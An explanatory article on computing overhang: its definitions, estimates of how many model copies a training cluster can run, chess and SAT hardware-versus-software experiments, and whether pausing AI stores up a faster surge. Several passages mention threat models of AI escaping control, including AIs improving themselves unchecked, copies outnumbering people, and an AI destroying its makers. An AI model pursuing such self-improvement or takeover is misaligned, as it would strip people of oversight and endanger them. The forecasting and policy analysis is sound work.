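# Computing overhang and the effect of cheap computing on the pace of AI research

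## What a computing overhang is

A computing overhang exists when far more computing power is available for AI than developers have been able or allowed to use. The obstacle may be a missing idea or a legal limit, and in the meantime the chips are used for other work. Once the obstacle is removed, developers can switch those chips to AI much faster than anyone could build new ones, so AI might advance suddenly. Writers on the future of AI have used the idea since about 2010 to debate how suddenly very capable AI could arrive. More recently, opponents of pausing AI development have often argued that a limit now would lead to a faster surge later.

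### What developers use computing power for

"Compute" means computing power used for AI. People measure the size of a job in operations (single additions or multiplications) and the speed of a machine in operations per second. The usual yardstick for machines is Nvidia's H100 chip, which has a rated speed of 1,979 trillion low-precision operations per second, according to the *AI Chip Users Documentation* from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI. Epoch AI converts other chips into "H100-equivalents" so that it can add them up.

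A language model consists largely of parameters, adjustable numbers that often run to hundreds of billions. Training sets their values. The model processes an enormous body of text split into tokens, pieces about three quarters of a word long, and software repeatedly adjusts the parameters so that the model predicts the next token a little better. A large training run occupies a whole cluster of chips for months. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained its early-2025 model GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days.

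Running the finished model, or "inference", takes about two operations per token for each parameter the model uses on that token, according to the rule of thumb in Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* (2025). Generating one token takes very little computing compared with a training run, but a popular model generates trillions of tokens a day.

The remaining compute goes to research: small-scale trial runs, generating artificial training data, and models that are never released. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that the final runs behind released models took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research and development (R&D) compute in 2024. For the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, they found 22.6% and 12.3%. These are shares of spending. Final runs probably made up a somewhat higher share of actual operations,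 because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently. In 2025 OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between R&D and running models, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

For the most part, the same chips can do all of this work. A company that finishes a training run can start serving the model on the same cluster, so an overhang, where one exists, can produce results quickly.

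Hardware is only one input to progress. Better methods also get more out of the same chips. LessWrong, a web forum with a wiki entry on computing overhang, gives the example of a production-planning problem that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Better hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for a factor of about 43,000. One benchmark is weak evidence of the ratio elsewhere, but it shows that hardware and algorithms can improve separately. Data is a third input, since a model with no more data to train on gains little from more chips. *Counting AGIs*, a post on the same forum, extended to 2040 an Epoch AI projection of the largest feasible training runs. In the extended projection, electric power is the limit from 2030 and data from 2038.

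How much compute advanced AI needs depends on the methods used, because better methods reduce the compute required. In his report on the speed of AI progress, published by Coefficient Giving, Tom Davidson therefore asks how much compute would have been enough to train human-level AI with the ideas of 2020, if experts had a few years to experiment with that much compute. He treats later improvements in methods as a separate quantity.

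### How the term came to mean several things

The Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg used the phrase "hardware overhang" in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), when summarising a talk he had given with Carl Shulman. Their paper, *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010), responded to the claim that cheap hardware would soon bring human-level AI. Sandberg reasoned that if hardware is what holds AI back, the first human-level AI will need about the biggest machine its makers can afford, leaving little for a second copy. If software is what holds it back, hardware will keep improving while researchers look for the missing ideas. By the time they find them, there will be far more hardware than one AI needs, so they can immediately run many copies, or faster or larger versions.

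Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon described the same situation in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012) and called it a "computing overhang". In their version, chips keep getting cheaper while the algorithms for general intelligence prove very hard to find. Once someone finds them, the AIs can spread across the existing hardware and soon outnumber people. AI Impacts, a forecasting research project, defined the overhang in *Hardware overhang* (2018) as a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time developers have the software for one. It also described the alternative, in which developers have the software while hardware is still expensive, so the first powerful AIs are expensive and therefore rare.

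The LessWrong wiki emphasizes methods over hardware. By its definition, an overhang occurs when new algorithms use existing computers far more efficiently than the old ones did. Another sense of the term spread in 2023, as proposals to limit large training runs gained support. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* (2023) defines overhang without reference to copies, as the extent to which leading labs could quickly make their systems more capable, mainly by training with more compute, if they wanted to and the rules allowed it.

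For the post *Taboo "compute overhang"*, the author asked some friends what "hardware overhang" meant and got different answers. The most common was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. The author considered this definition useless unless it specifies the methods, because very little hardware would be enough with arbitrarily good ones. The author preferred to define the term as meaning that the largest training runs could quickly be scaled up, but mainly advised avoiding it or defining it every time. One reader objected that this definition had little to do with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's use of "hardware overhang" in *Superintelligence* (2014), which concerned what happens after human-level AI exists. Another listed at least seven things they had used the term to mean.

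OpenAI has since added the term "capability overhang". Its economist Alex Martin-Richmond, quoted in IT Brief UK, uses it to mean that many people have not yet learned to use what current models can do, so unlike a computing overhang, it does not refer to an amount of hardware.

### Running, training and algorithmic overhangs

Most of these uses come down to three situations, which differ in what the obstacle is.

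In a running overhang, there is already enough hardware to run very many copies of an advanced AI, or very fast copies, but no one has developed the AI yet. Once a developer has trained it, the number of copies can go from one to a great many in the time it takes to load the model onto other chips. Sandberg uses "overhang" in this sense, as do Muehlhauser and Salamon and the 2018 definition.

A training overhang exists when there is enough hardware to train a much larger model than any so far, but a rule, a lack of money or a lack of interest keeps it unused. The overhang is naturally measured in factors of ten. If a law caps training runs at 10²⁶ operations while labs own chips that could do 10²⁸ in the same time, the overhang is two factors of ten, and repealing the law would allow a run a hundred times larger. How much more capable the resulting model would be also depends on what labs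 have learned from earlier runs.

Money can produce a mild version of this without any law. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chips worth 12 to 16 million H100s were in operation at the end of 2025, and that the five best-equipped developers probably used less than half of them. OpenAI alone used 10% to 15%. A developer with enough cash could bid for the chips these five weren't using, but those were already in use, many of them to choose posts and advertisements for social media feeds or to serve cloud customers. The price of an hour on an AI chip also rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, which suggests there was no large unwanted surplus. The room to expand this way is also shrinking. If OpenAI and Anthropic together start with a fifth of the world's AI compute and quadruple their stock each year while the world's triples, they will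 hold about 80% of it within five years.

An algorithmic overhang exists when better methods, either known but unused or within reach, would get much more out of the same hardware. Anyone who learns of such a method can then train and run models with less computing, including small groups far from the leading labs. This is the hardest of the three overhangs to measure, because nobody can count undiscovered ideas. A reader of *Taboo "compute overhang"* still thought it worth naming, as the possibility that the field is one or a few easy insights away from human-level AI on a much smaller budget than today's largest runs.

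The three can occur together, and one can contribute to another. For instance, a limit on training alone does not stop factories from making chips. When the limit ends, labs can train a larger model and then run it on more hardware.

### How many copies one training cluster can run

A calculation with invented numbers shows why the running overhang can be so large. A company owns a cluster that performs 10¹⁹ useful operations per second, which is what 20,000 chips would deliver at about a quarter of the H100's advertised speed. It trains a model for 10⁷ seconds, a little under four months, which takes 10¹⁹ × 10⁷ = 10²⁶ operations.

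The model has 500 billion parameters and uses all of them on every token, so generating a token takes 2 × 500 billion = 10¹² operations. When training ends, the cluster is free to run the model and can generate 10¹⁹ ÷ 10¹² = 10 million tokens per second. If each copy generates ten tokens per second, or about 450 words a minute, the cluster can run a million copies at once without any new chips.

In symbols, if training took C operations over T seconds, a token costs c operations and a copy produces r tokens per second, then

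copies = C ÷ (T × c × r).

The size of the model drops out of this. Training costs about six operations per parameter for each token of text, two for the prediction and four to work out the adjustments, against two for running. With N parameters and D tokens of training text, C is 6ND and c is 2N, which leaves

copies = 3D ÷ (T × r).

The hypothetical model was trained on about 33 trillion tokens, and the formula again gives a million copies. The overhang arises because the cluster must be large enough to process a vast amount of text in a few months, and the same capacity is then available to run copies of the finished model. A model with more parameters needs a bigger cluster to process the same text in the same time, but the number of copies that cluster can run stays the same, whereas training on more text in the same time increases it.

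Published estimates follow the same logic. According to *Counting AGIs*, Davidson estimated that GPT-4's training cluster performed 3 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, enough to run 300,000 copies. Each later generation with ten times the parameters and ten times the data would allow about ten times more copies. *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* (devrandom, 2024) starts from measured speeds instead. Meta trained a version of Llama 3 on about 24,000 chips, each of which could generate some 2,000 tokens per second, enough for 1.2 million copies at 40 tokens per second. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei also expects that the resources used for one training run could run millions of copies, each at 10 to 100 times human speed. Holden Karnofsky gave an older figure of several hundred million copies, each running for a year, in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* on his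 blog Cold Takes. He based it on a forecast of what human-level AI would cost to train around 2036, so it assumes a far larger training run than any to date.

The arithmetic overstates how fast the cluster could generate text, because chips doing this work spend much of their time fetching numbers from memory. Epoch AI assumes that they achieve only 5% to 30% of their rated speed. At a tenth of the useful speed it had in training, the hypothetical cluster would run 100,000 copies. Jason Li therefore started from the chips' memory when he estimated how many AI agents the chips shipped worldwide through 2027 could run. On Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* page, he put the number at 33 to 171 million at once for the leading models.

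One running copy of a model also does not necessarily do the work of one person. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that OpenAI had enough hardware for about 7 million "digital workers" on the tasks its models could do, with a range from 400,000 to 300 million. The range is wide mostly because it is uncertain how many tokens equal a day of human work. Estimates based on the speed of human thought put it at about 240,000 tokens, while those based on GPT-5's token use on software tasks that take people a known time put it between 800,000 and 8 million.

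It is also unclear how capable a million copies would be together. devrandom argued that they could form a "collective superintelligence", since any improvement to one can be copied to all the others at once. Readers replied that identical copies share the same blind spots, and that groups of language models had so far been only a little smarter than a single one. devrandom also conceded that if many weaker models working together reach human level before a single model does, each unit of human-level work will require more hardware, and the overhang will be smaller at that point.

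### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement comes from different views about what limits AI progress. Sandberg suspected that the limit is a shortage of insights, which extra researchers and chips do little to relieve. He thought 10,000 people working for one year would probably not achieve more than 1,000 people working for ten. On that view, hardware gets ahead of software, and AI arrives late and abruptly. Those who think hardware is the limit expect AI to arrive earlier and then grow in step with the supply of chips.

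People also disagree about whether the amount of available compute can increase suddenly. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, but that growth took a year and hundreds of billions of dollars. A sudden increase would have to come from chips that now do other work, or from a new way of making computers, such as the proposed method of building them molecule by molecule.

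The dispute over restraint is about whether labs later make up the progress that a rule holds back. Suppose a government freezes the size of training runs for two years and then lifts the limit. Labs might quickly catch up to where they would have been without the freeze, or they might resume at the old pace and stay two years behind. AI Impacts thinks the truth is somewhere in between. It adds that how the limit ends matters as much as how well labs catch up, because a limit that rises a little each year causes no surge even if labs are very good at catching up.

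## Whether hardware or software sets the date of advanced AI

People forecasting advanced AI have argued since at least the 1990s about whether its arrival depends on when computers become powerful enough or on when researchers find the ideas needed to program them. The answer also affects how large a running overhang there will be when advanced AI arrives.

### The hardware argument

Shulman and Sandberg described the hardware argument in 2010. It holds that inexpensive computers will have more processing power than the human brain within a few decades, and that programmers will probably develop human-level AI within two decades after that. Together, these premises imply that human-level AI will probably arrive before 2060.

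In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Carnegie Mellon roboticist Hans Moravec gave a well-known estimate of the brain's processing power. He began with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because scientists understand its job well and robot vision programs do something similar. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. A program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 100 × 1 million × 10 = 1 billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives an estimate of 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second, for the whole brain.

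The largest supercomputers of 1998 had within a factor of a hundred of the computing power Moravec thought was needed to imitate a human mind. But they cost tens of millions of dollars, and he doubted that anyone would use one to imitate a single person. He expected humanlike machines to make economic sense once that much power cost about $1,000, which he predicted would happen in the 2020s. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) also compared the brain's processing power with the trend in hardware, and made a case for superhuman AI within the first third of the 21st century.

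None of this explains where the software would come from, and critics of the hardware argument have usually attacked it on that point. Moravec answered that faster machines change how people make programs, because the machines take over some of the work of invention. At 1 MIPS, the best vision programs were handcrafted to waste nothing. At 100 MIPS, programs could weigh many hypotheses using large numbers of parameters, and learning software set those parameters better than overworked programmers could. In the late 1980s, programs that read printed text relied on hand-built detectors for parts of letters. When computers passed 100 MIPS, programs appeared that could learn unusual typefaces from examples.

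Moravec also blamed weak hardware for AI's disappointing record up to then. Computers in general became 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but the typical AI program still ran at about 1 MIPS in 1990. Funding had shrunk and was split among more research groups, which bought cheaper machines. After 1990 the power available to a single program doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and programs began to recognize speech and steer cars along roads. Chess was the main exception to this stagnation before 1990, because computer companies lent chess programmers their biggest machines for the publicity.

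### Brute force

In its extreme form, the hardware argument requires almost no understanding of intelligence. In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, imagined a future in which people run brain emulations on nanocomputers, hypothetical machines with molecule-sized parts. He said he didn't really believe in this future. He expected instead that someone would "brute-force" a dangerous AI on a nanocomputer and that the world would end soon afterwards.

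He didn't explain there how the brute force would work. One possibility is large-scale search, in which a computer tries an enormous number of options and keeps the best. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, worked largely this way, examining 200 million positions a second. To find an AI by search, a computer would have to try programs instead of chess moves. There are 2ⁿ possible programs that are n bits long, so every extra bit doubles the work. A computer a thousand times faster could search programs only ten bits longer. Even a program of 1,000 bits, about the length of a short sentence, is one of roughly 10³⁰¹ candidates, which is too many for any computer, including a nanocomputer, to search blindly.

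Simulated evolution is much more efficient because it builds on partial successes. A programmer creates a population of simple artificial brains, tests them, copies the best with small random changes, and repeats. Natural selection produced human intelligence in roughly this way, without any understanding of how intelligence works. Simulated evolution could still require an enormous amount of computing. As an invented example, suppose a million simulated brains each run for one year at Moravec's 10¹⁴ instructions per second, and the process takes a million generations. Each life would take about 3 × 10²¹ instructions and the whole project about 3 × 10³³, some thirty million times as much as a training run of 10²⁶ operations. Simulating the brains' world would take still more. A clever designer could reduce the total by starting with tiny brains and skipping many generations. Nobody knows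 how many generations would be enough, so the true requirement could be many factors of ten higher or lower.

One of Yudkowsky's readers doubted that any realistic amount of computing power could brute-force AI and asked for an argument that it could. Another thought that computers such as IBM's Roadrunner already had the processing power of an average brain and lacked only the software.

Neural network training today lies somewhere between brute force and design. People choose the network's structure and goal, and the computer sets the parameters, calculating which way to adjust each one instead of trying random changes as evolution does. In 2019, the computer scientist Richard Sutton concluded from such successes that general methods that use more computation have been the most effective, by a large margin, over 70 years of AI research. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety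 and Security* (2025) quotes this conclusion with approval. It supports a weaker version of Yudkowsky's claim, that compute can replace a great deal of human insight, but only after someone has found a method that can use the compute.

### The reply that software is the limit

Shulman and Sandberg accepted that hardware would probably keep improving, and spent much of their talk on whether better hardware had made AI better. According to *Why early singularities are softer*, they found that the link was weak in many areas. Faster machines had helped with chess, text processing and computer vision, but better software often brought bigger improvements. Since 1970, hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science 20-fold, but AI had not improved as radically.

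Sandberg attributed this to a shortage of insights. He thought insights had to come one after another, because researchers can't move on from an experiment until they have its results.

The overhang grows with the wait for those insights. Suppose the first human-level AI needs a computer of a certain size, and the amount of computing a dollar buys doubles every two years. If researchers find the missing ideas just as that computer becomes affordable, its owners can run one AI at first. The number they can run for the same money then doubles every two years, so the change is gradual. If the ideas take another 20 years, the same money will buy about 1,000 (2¹⁰) times as much computing, and the owners can run about 1,000 AIs on the first day. After a 30-year delay, they can run about 33,000. In general, if the ideas come d years after the hardware is good enough, and price-performance doubles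 every h years, the overhang is a factor of 2^(d/h).

For this reason Sandberg thought it was hard to argue coherently that advanced AI would arrive late but smoothly. He considered an abrupt arrival dangerous, since most societies would be unprepared and developers would be tempted to cut corners on safety to be first. As remedies, he considered removing software obstacles early, while hardware was still scarce, and slowing the improvement of chips, though he doubted that anyone would want to do the latter.

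However, AI that arrives late doesn't have to arrive abruptly. In the online discussion *Superintelligence 6*, a reader of Bostrom's book pointed out that an overhang requires a sudden jump in the ability to use the spare hardware. Such a jump might happen if the right algorithm doesn't work at all until the last piece is in place, but spare hardware alone doesn't explain it. If software improves in many small steps, each step puts some of the idle hardware to work, and AI could arrive late but gradually. Shulman and Sandberg's conclusion therefore requires the further assumption that the last insight matters far more than the ones before it.

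Their billionfold figure is also weaker evidence than it seems. If Moravec was right, most AI programs had not been benefiting from better hardware. The computing power they ran on rose from about 1 MIPS in 1970 to 500 MIPS in 1998. Even if the yearly doubling continued until 2010, a typical program would have gained a factor of about two million, or 1/500 of a billion.

It's also unclear what an "equal" gain in intelligence would be. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, notes that the number of transistors in the best circuits grew 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but that few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, in which exponential growth in compute produced only linear gains in performance. Thorstad uses this to argue against an intelligence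 explosion, in which AI improves itself at an accelerating rate. Hardware could still matter to the date of advanced AI, however. If every tenfold increase in compute adds about the same amount of ability, exponentially growing hardware produces steady progress, and a billionfold increase adds about nine times as much ability as a tenfold one.

### Old and new programs on old and new machines

Chess makes it possible to separate the effects of hardware and software, because programs from different decades can play each other at any chosen speed. Strength is usually measured by Elo rating, which is based on game results. A player rated 100 points above an opponent should score about 64% of the available points, and one rated 400 points higher about 91%. In *Historic trends in chess AI*, AI Impacts found that the rating of the best program rose in nearly a straight line for decades. The largest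 jump, in 2008, equaled only about four years of normal progress and was partly due to new hardware.

*Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), a LessWrong post by the user hippke, estimated how slow a computer could be and still play chess at Kasparov's level with modern software. To simulate slower computers, hippke limited the number of positions that the program Stockfish 8 could examine, then had it play thousands of games against slower versions of itself and older programs. Stockfish reached Kasparov's rating of 2850 at 68 MIPS. A 486 chip from 1994, common in desktop computers, runs at about 70 MIPS, so with better software a home computer could have matched Kasparov three years before Deep Blue did. By Moravec's conversion, Deep Blue was equivalent to about 3 million MIPS when playing chess, more than 40,000 times what Stockfish needed, although IBM had built special chips for it that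 could search quickly by simple methods.

Modern software's advantage over the desktop programs of the time was equivalent to at most a little over ten years of hardware progress, or a factor of 100 to 1,000 in compute. The advantage was smaller on even older machines, since a very slow computer can't do much with any program. A chess program based on a neural network also performed worse on slow hardware than Stockfish did. hippke allowed Stockfish 1 gigabyte of memory, which was almost unheard of on a 486, but estimated that this changed the result by less than a year. One reader objected that the experiment shows only that an overhang existed in chess in the 1990s. Today's chess programs may be close to the best possible, in which case little of that overhang is left.

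Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described another complication in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* Programmers write for the machines of their day, so some apparent improvement in software is really adaptation to bigger computers. To measure this, he proposed running a new program on old hardware and an old program on new hardware, and offered up to $10,000 for a convincing experiment.

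hippke (2021), in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, took up the second half. Rebel 6, a strong program from the 1990s, played 1,911 games against Stockfish 13 on the same modern machine. It drew 18 and lost the rest. From these results, hippke estimated that the new computer, with about 200 times the compute, had raised Rebel's rating from 2415 to 2689. Stockfish's rating was 3630. Hardware had therefore closed 274 of the 1,215 points between them, or 23%, and hippke credited software with the other 77%. A comparison over only eight years, between Stockfish 3 and Stockfish 13, gave about half to each. hippke's explanation is that each doubling of compute adds fewer points than the last, so hardware gets a smaller share of the credit over a longer period.

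These percentages credit software with all the gains that hardware alone didn't produce, but hippke's two experiments together suggest that some of those gains required both. Stockfish 8 reached 2850 on a machine slower than Rebel's old Pentium, so new software alone would have added at least 435 points on the old computer. New hardware alone added 274 points, and the two together added 1,215, which leaves up to about 500 points that neither would have provided alone. This calculation is rough because the ratings come from different lists and different versions of Stockfish, but it suggests that Christiano's third factor was large.

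A similar test outside chess showed the same pattern. In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (2020), Fichte, Hecher and Szeider tested programs that look for a way to make a complicated logical formula true. They gave each program 15 minutes for each of 200 formulas. The table shows how many formulas the best program of each generation solved.

| | Programs from 1996–2003 | Programs from 2016–2019 |
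| --- | --- | --- |
| Computer from 1999 | 73 | 106 |
| Computer from 2019 | 93 | 195 |

The new programs on the old computer narrowly beat the old programs on the new one, and Fichte and colleagues concluded that software had mattered at least as much as hardware. But more than half of the total improvement required both. Replacing only the computer added 20 solved formulas and replacing only the programs added 33, while replacing both added 122.

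Several of Christiano's readers doubted that people can learn much about AI in general from chess. Chess programs improved through a long series of small tricks, whereas in other fields a single paper has sometimes cut the compute required by many factors of ten. Another reader gave the example of KataGo, a Go program built on a neural network. On a single processor core, and with almost no looking ahead, it plays at a level that older programs couldn't reach even on large clusters, but training such a network would have been impractical on the computers of twenty years earlier. Christiano replied that he would still learn something about neural networks from how quickly software improves in other fields.

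### Bostrom on whether faster hardware is desirable

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom concluded that faster progress in hardware would probably be undesirable on balance. The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 27* outlines his reasons. Better hardware would bring machine intelligence sooner, leaving less time to prepare. It would also make up for poor methods, allowing developers to succeed with less understanding of what they were building. Bostrom thought such brute-force methods would probably be more dangerous.

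His third reason was the overhang. More spare hardware when advanced AI was first built would mean a faster intelligence explosion, with less time to respond and less chance of limiting how much hardware an AI could reach. It would also give small projects a better chance of success, and he expected them to be less careful about safety. One possible advantage he saw was that a fast explosion makes it more likely that a single decision-making power ends up in charge, which could prevent a dangerous contest between several.

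In his overall judgment, Bostrom gives weight to everyone who might ever live. Faster progress looks better to someone who cares only about people alive today, since most of them will die within a century unless advanced technology saves them.

Bostrom also judged the risks of waiting to be low compared with the risk from AI itself. Kenzi Amodei, whose objections appear in the same guide, questioned this. Amodei argued that there are at least 10²² stars, yet astronomers see no sign of other civilizations, so almost no planet must get past some step between being lifeless and producing a civilization that spreads through space. If that step is still ahead of humanity, it probably isn't a runaway AI, because such an AI would spread and be visible. Other dangers would then be worse than they appear, and waiting would be riskier. The argument has a gap, as a reader pointed out, because an AI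 could destroy its makers and never leave the planet. Amodei also doubted Bostrom's suggestion that existing hardware was already good enough for the uses that help people communicate and deliberate, since people in the 1960s could have thought the same about their hardware.

Whether hardware or software limits AI progress affects Bostrom's case. If hardware is the limit, faster hardware progress brings AI forward but leaves little spare hardware when it arrives. If software is the limit, faster hardware progress barely changes the date but adds to the overhang. If both matter, it does some of each. Because an earlier arrival and a larger overhang are partly alternatives, counting the full harm of both would make hardware progress look worse than it is.

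### What has happened since the 2010s

Since the early 2010s, the leading AI projects have used nearly all the compute they could afford. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that the compute used to train notable models has grown about fourfold a year, and about ten-million-fold over roughly a decade. Moore's law, the historical doubling of the number of transistors on a chip every two years, would have produced only about 32-fold growth in ten years. Most of the growth must have come from bigger budgets and chips better suited to the work.

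In hindsight, AI researchers had a training overhang around 2012. The world had enough hardware for much larger training runs, but nobody yet had good reason to pay for them. Developers took more than a decade to use up this overhang, raising money for each larger run mainly on the performance of the previous one. In Moravec's history of 1960 to 1990, powerful computers likewise existed but AI researchers couldn't afford them. His forecast of processing power has held up fairly well. An H100 has a rated speed about twenty times his figure for the brain, although its operations are simpler than the instructions he counted and it costs far more than $1,000.

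The claim that AI would follow once the hardware was available has also held up well. Moravec wrote that many experienced researchers of his day thought a few centuries was a more believable estimate for fully intelligent machines. By September 2026, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, were trying to measure how strongly AI systems speed up research on their own successors. Developers had found that existing methods kept improving as they added compute, and they bought as much of it as they could. This does not fit Shulman and Sandberg's software-limited case, in which hardware piles up unused while researchers search for a missing insight.

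New ideas were still necessary, but many of them depended on hardware. An earlier study estimated that improvements in training methods between 2012 and 2023 let language models reach the same performance with 22,000 times less compute. Gundlach and colleagues tried to reproduce this gain by removing modern improvements from small models one at a time, but the changes they tested accounted for less than a factor of ten. They then compared the LSTM, the main type of language network before 2017, with the Transformer, which replaced it. The Transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach an easy target and about one twenty-ninth to reach a harder one. If that trend held up to the compute budgets of 2023, the early form of the Transformer would need about 350 times less compute than the LSTM.

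Gundlach and colleagues could account for a factor of about 3,400. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that came from two changes that help more at larger scale: the Transformer, and a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of text it learns from. For someone training very small models, methods improved only about 20-fold, less than hardware did. The chess and logic tests showed the same pattern, with the best new programs gaining the most from new machines. Because the gains depend on scale, a researcher with a small computer might try an important idea and find it only slightly useful, so more hardware helps people find the missing software, up to a point.

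These results have a wide margin of error. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, so the figures for 2023 assume that the trend holds for training runs many thousands of times larger. Progress toward a fixed level of performance has also been fast in some cases. According to Cunningham and colleagues, better methods reduced the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model from OpenAI, by a factor of about 700 in seven years. GPT-2 is small by current standards, so people without giant computing clusters do get some of the benefit.

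The period since 2012 therefore supports a modest version of the hardware argument. Cheap, plentiful compute was necessary, and once it was available the ideas followed within a couple of decades. The period gives little support to brute force in Yudkowsky's sense, because developers relied on a few important inventions and never had anything like a nanocomputer. Shulman and Sandberg were right that the outcome depends on which input is scarce, but for most of this period that input has been compute.

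A running overhang can appear even when compute is scarce, because neural networks take far more compute to train than to run, as hippke noted in 2020. Sandberg's expectation that an early, hardware-limited arrival would be gradual may therefore not hold for neural networks. The much larger overhang that would result from decades of idle hardware does become less likely when hardware is the limit.

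An algorithmic overhang also remains possible. If the next major method is like the Transformer in helping more at larger scales, companies with the largest clusters will benefit most and will need those clusters to find out how good it is. A method that works equally well at any scale would spread much more widely.

A large training overhang is harder to create while developers are spending all they can on bigger training runs. A collapse in investment could create one temporarily, though chip makers would soon cut production too. A legal limit that applied only to training could keep adding to the overhang for as long as the limit lasted.

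## The case that pausing AI stores up a faster surge

Some opponents of a pause argue that halting AI development for a few years and then resuming could be more dangerous than never stopping.

### How a pause could lead to a surge

Suppose governments agree to halt development of more capable models. People keep using the existing ones, which takes a great deal of compute, so companies keep making and improving chips. Some years later the pause ends, perhaps because a new president withdraws from the agreement. Developers can now get far more compute than they used for their last models. They skip the intermediate sizes they would otherwise have tried and train a much larger model, then run more copies of it than the old hardware could have supported. Everyone else has less time to adapt to each advance.

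The skipped models matter because each would have served as a warning. When a developer quadruples the computing used in its training runs every year, it learns from each new model what goes wrong at that level of ability, and so do its customers and regulators. A developer that makes five years' worth of progress in a few months may face all of those problems at once. A pause could cause this harm even if it delayed advanced AI by years, because AI could still pass through the most dangerous stage faster than it would have without the pause.

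Methods can accumulate in the same way. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a plan for slowing AI down. One reader replied that during any pause, researchers would keep working in private and companies would keep improving the tools around existing models, so the first model trained afterwards would benefit from all of this and better hardware at once. The reader also expected many more groups to be able to build dangerous AI by then, and thought a government could watch two leading labs but not thousands of companies with large data centers.

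Another reader considered a shutdown lasting decades, during which chip factories expand and chip designs improve. The shutdown would be followed by a takeoff, the period in which AI goes from automating AI research to far exceeding human experts. The reader thought the extra hardware might make the takeoff so fast that the shutdown would do more harm than good.

In 2014 Bostrom objected to faster hardware progress, partly because of the overhang. In 2026 he extended this worry to pauses, warning that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good. In many of the cases he modelled, the best policy was to move quickly to the brink of very powerful AI and pause only briefly there. A short pause also leaves less time for chips to accumulate.

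### A five-year pause in numbers

During a pause, chips get cheaper and people buy more of them. The second effect can be much larger than the first.

If price-performance rises by 49% a year, a dollar buys about seven times as much compute after five years (1.49⁵ ≈ 7.3). A developer with the same budget could then order a cluster about seven times as powerful, but would have to wait for delivery.

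Suppose that installed compute, the total capacity of all existing chips, keeps doubling every six months. It doubles ten times in five years, so the world ends up with 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as much. Falling prices account for a factor of seven. The remaining factor of 140 has to come from people spending more on chips each year.

The table adds two cases in between.

| What happens during the five years | Increase by the end |
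| --- | --- |
| Chips get cheaper: compute that one dollar buys | 7-fold |
| Yearly spending stays at its level before the pause: installed compute | 15-fold |
| Installed compute triples every year, as it did in 2025 | 243-fold |
| Installed compute doubles every six months | 1,024-fold |

The 15-fold figure assumes that installed compute had been quadrupling each year before the pause and that no chips wear out. Spending stays flat in this case, but buyers spend five years adding better and better chips to the ones they already have. If they stopped buying, installed compute would not grow, however good the designs became, and developers would have to wait for factories to make new chips after the pause. The size of the overhang therefore depends more on continued building than on falling prices.

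The largest figure is also the least likely. The world spent hundreds of billions of dollars on AI compute in 2025, and 140 times as much would be tens of trillions a year, a large part of everything the world produces. Investors would be unlikely to spend that much on chips they couldn't use to build better AI. A surge near this size would require that more compute remain worth buying throughout the pause. The most detailed recent plan for slowing AI down is designed to keep it worth buying.

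### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026) is a year-by-year scenario, offered as a recommendation and not a prediction. In the scenario, developers would have built superintelligence, meaning AI better than the best humans at everything, in 2030 without government action, but an agreement between the United States and China delays it to 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who directs the group, told Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, that he most wants to prevent loss of control. He considers it very dangerous to let AIs take over AI research and improve themselves as fast as they can.

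In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text, explains how it would work. The two governments would take joint control of the supply of AI chips and move nearly all existing chips to licensed data centers that both can inspect. In the early 2030s they would let companies train more capable models, up to a ceiling that the governments would raise for everyone at the same time. In the mid-2030s they would stop at AIs about as able as the best human experts, then put enormous numbers of them to work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend.

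Most of the progress along the way comes from more compute, as chip production keeps growing quickly. Companies have to publish their research, which makes looking for new methods less profitable, and regulators forbid the methods they consider too dangerous. Software still improves somewhat, which the authors think is unavoidable because alignment research produces better methods.

The AI Futures Project prefers hardware growth mainly because governments can control chips more easily than ideas. Once a company publishes a method, anyone can use it, including a secret project run by a country that is cheating. If the legitimate companies advanced mainly through better methods, the secret project could copy them and keep up. But it would have few chips. The AI Futures Project imagines one with the equivalent of 500,000 H100s in a world that has 200 million at the start of 2029, or one four-hundredth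 of the total. A reader asked why this project would need more than ten years to cover ground that an open race would have covered in about one. The group answered that compute drives most of the progress and the project has very little of it.

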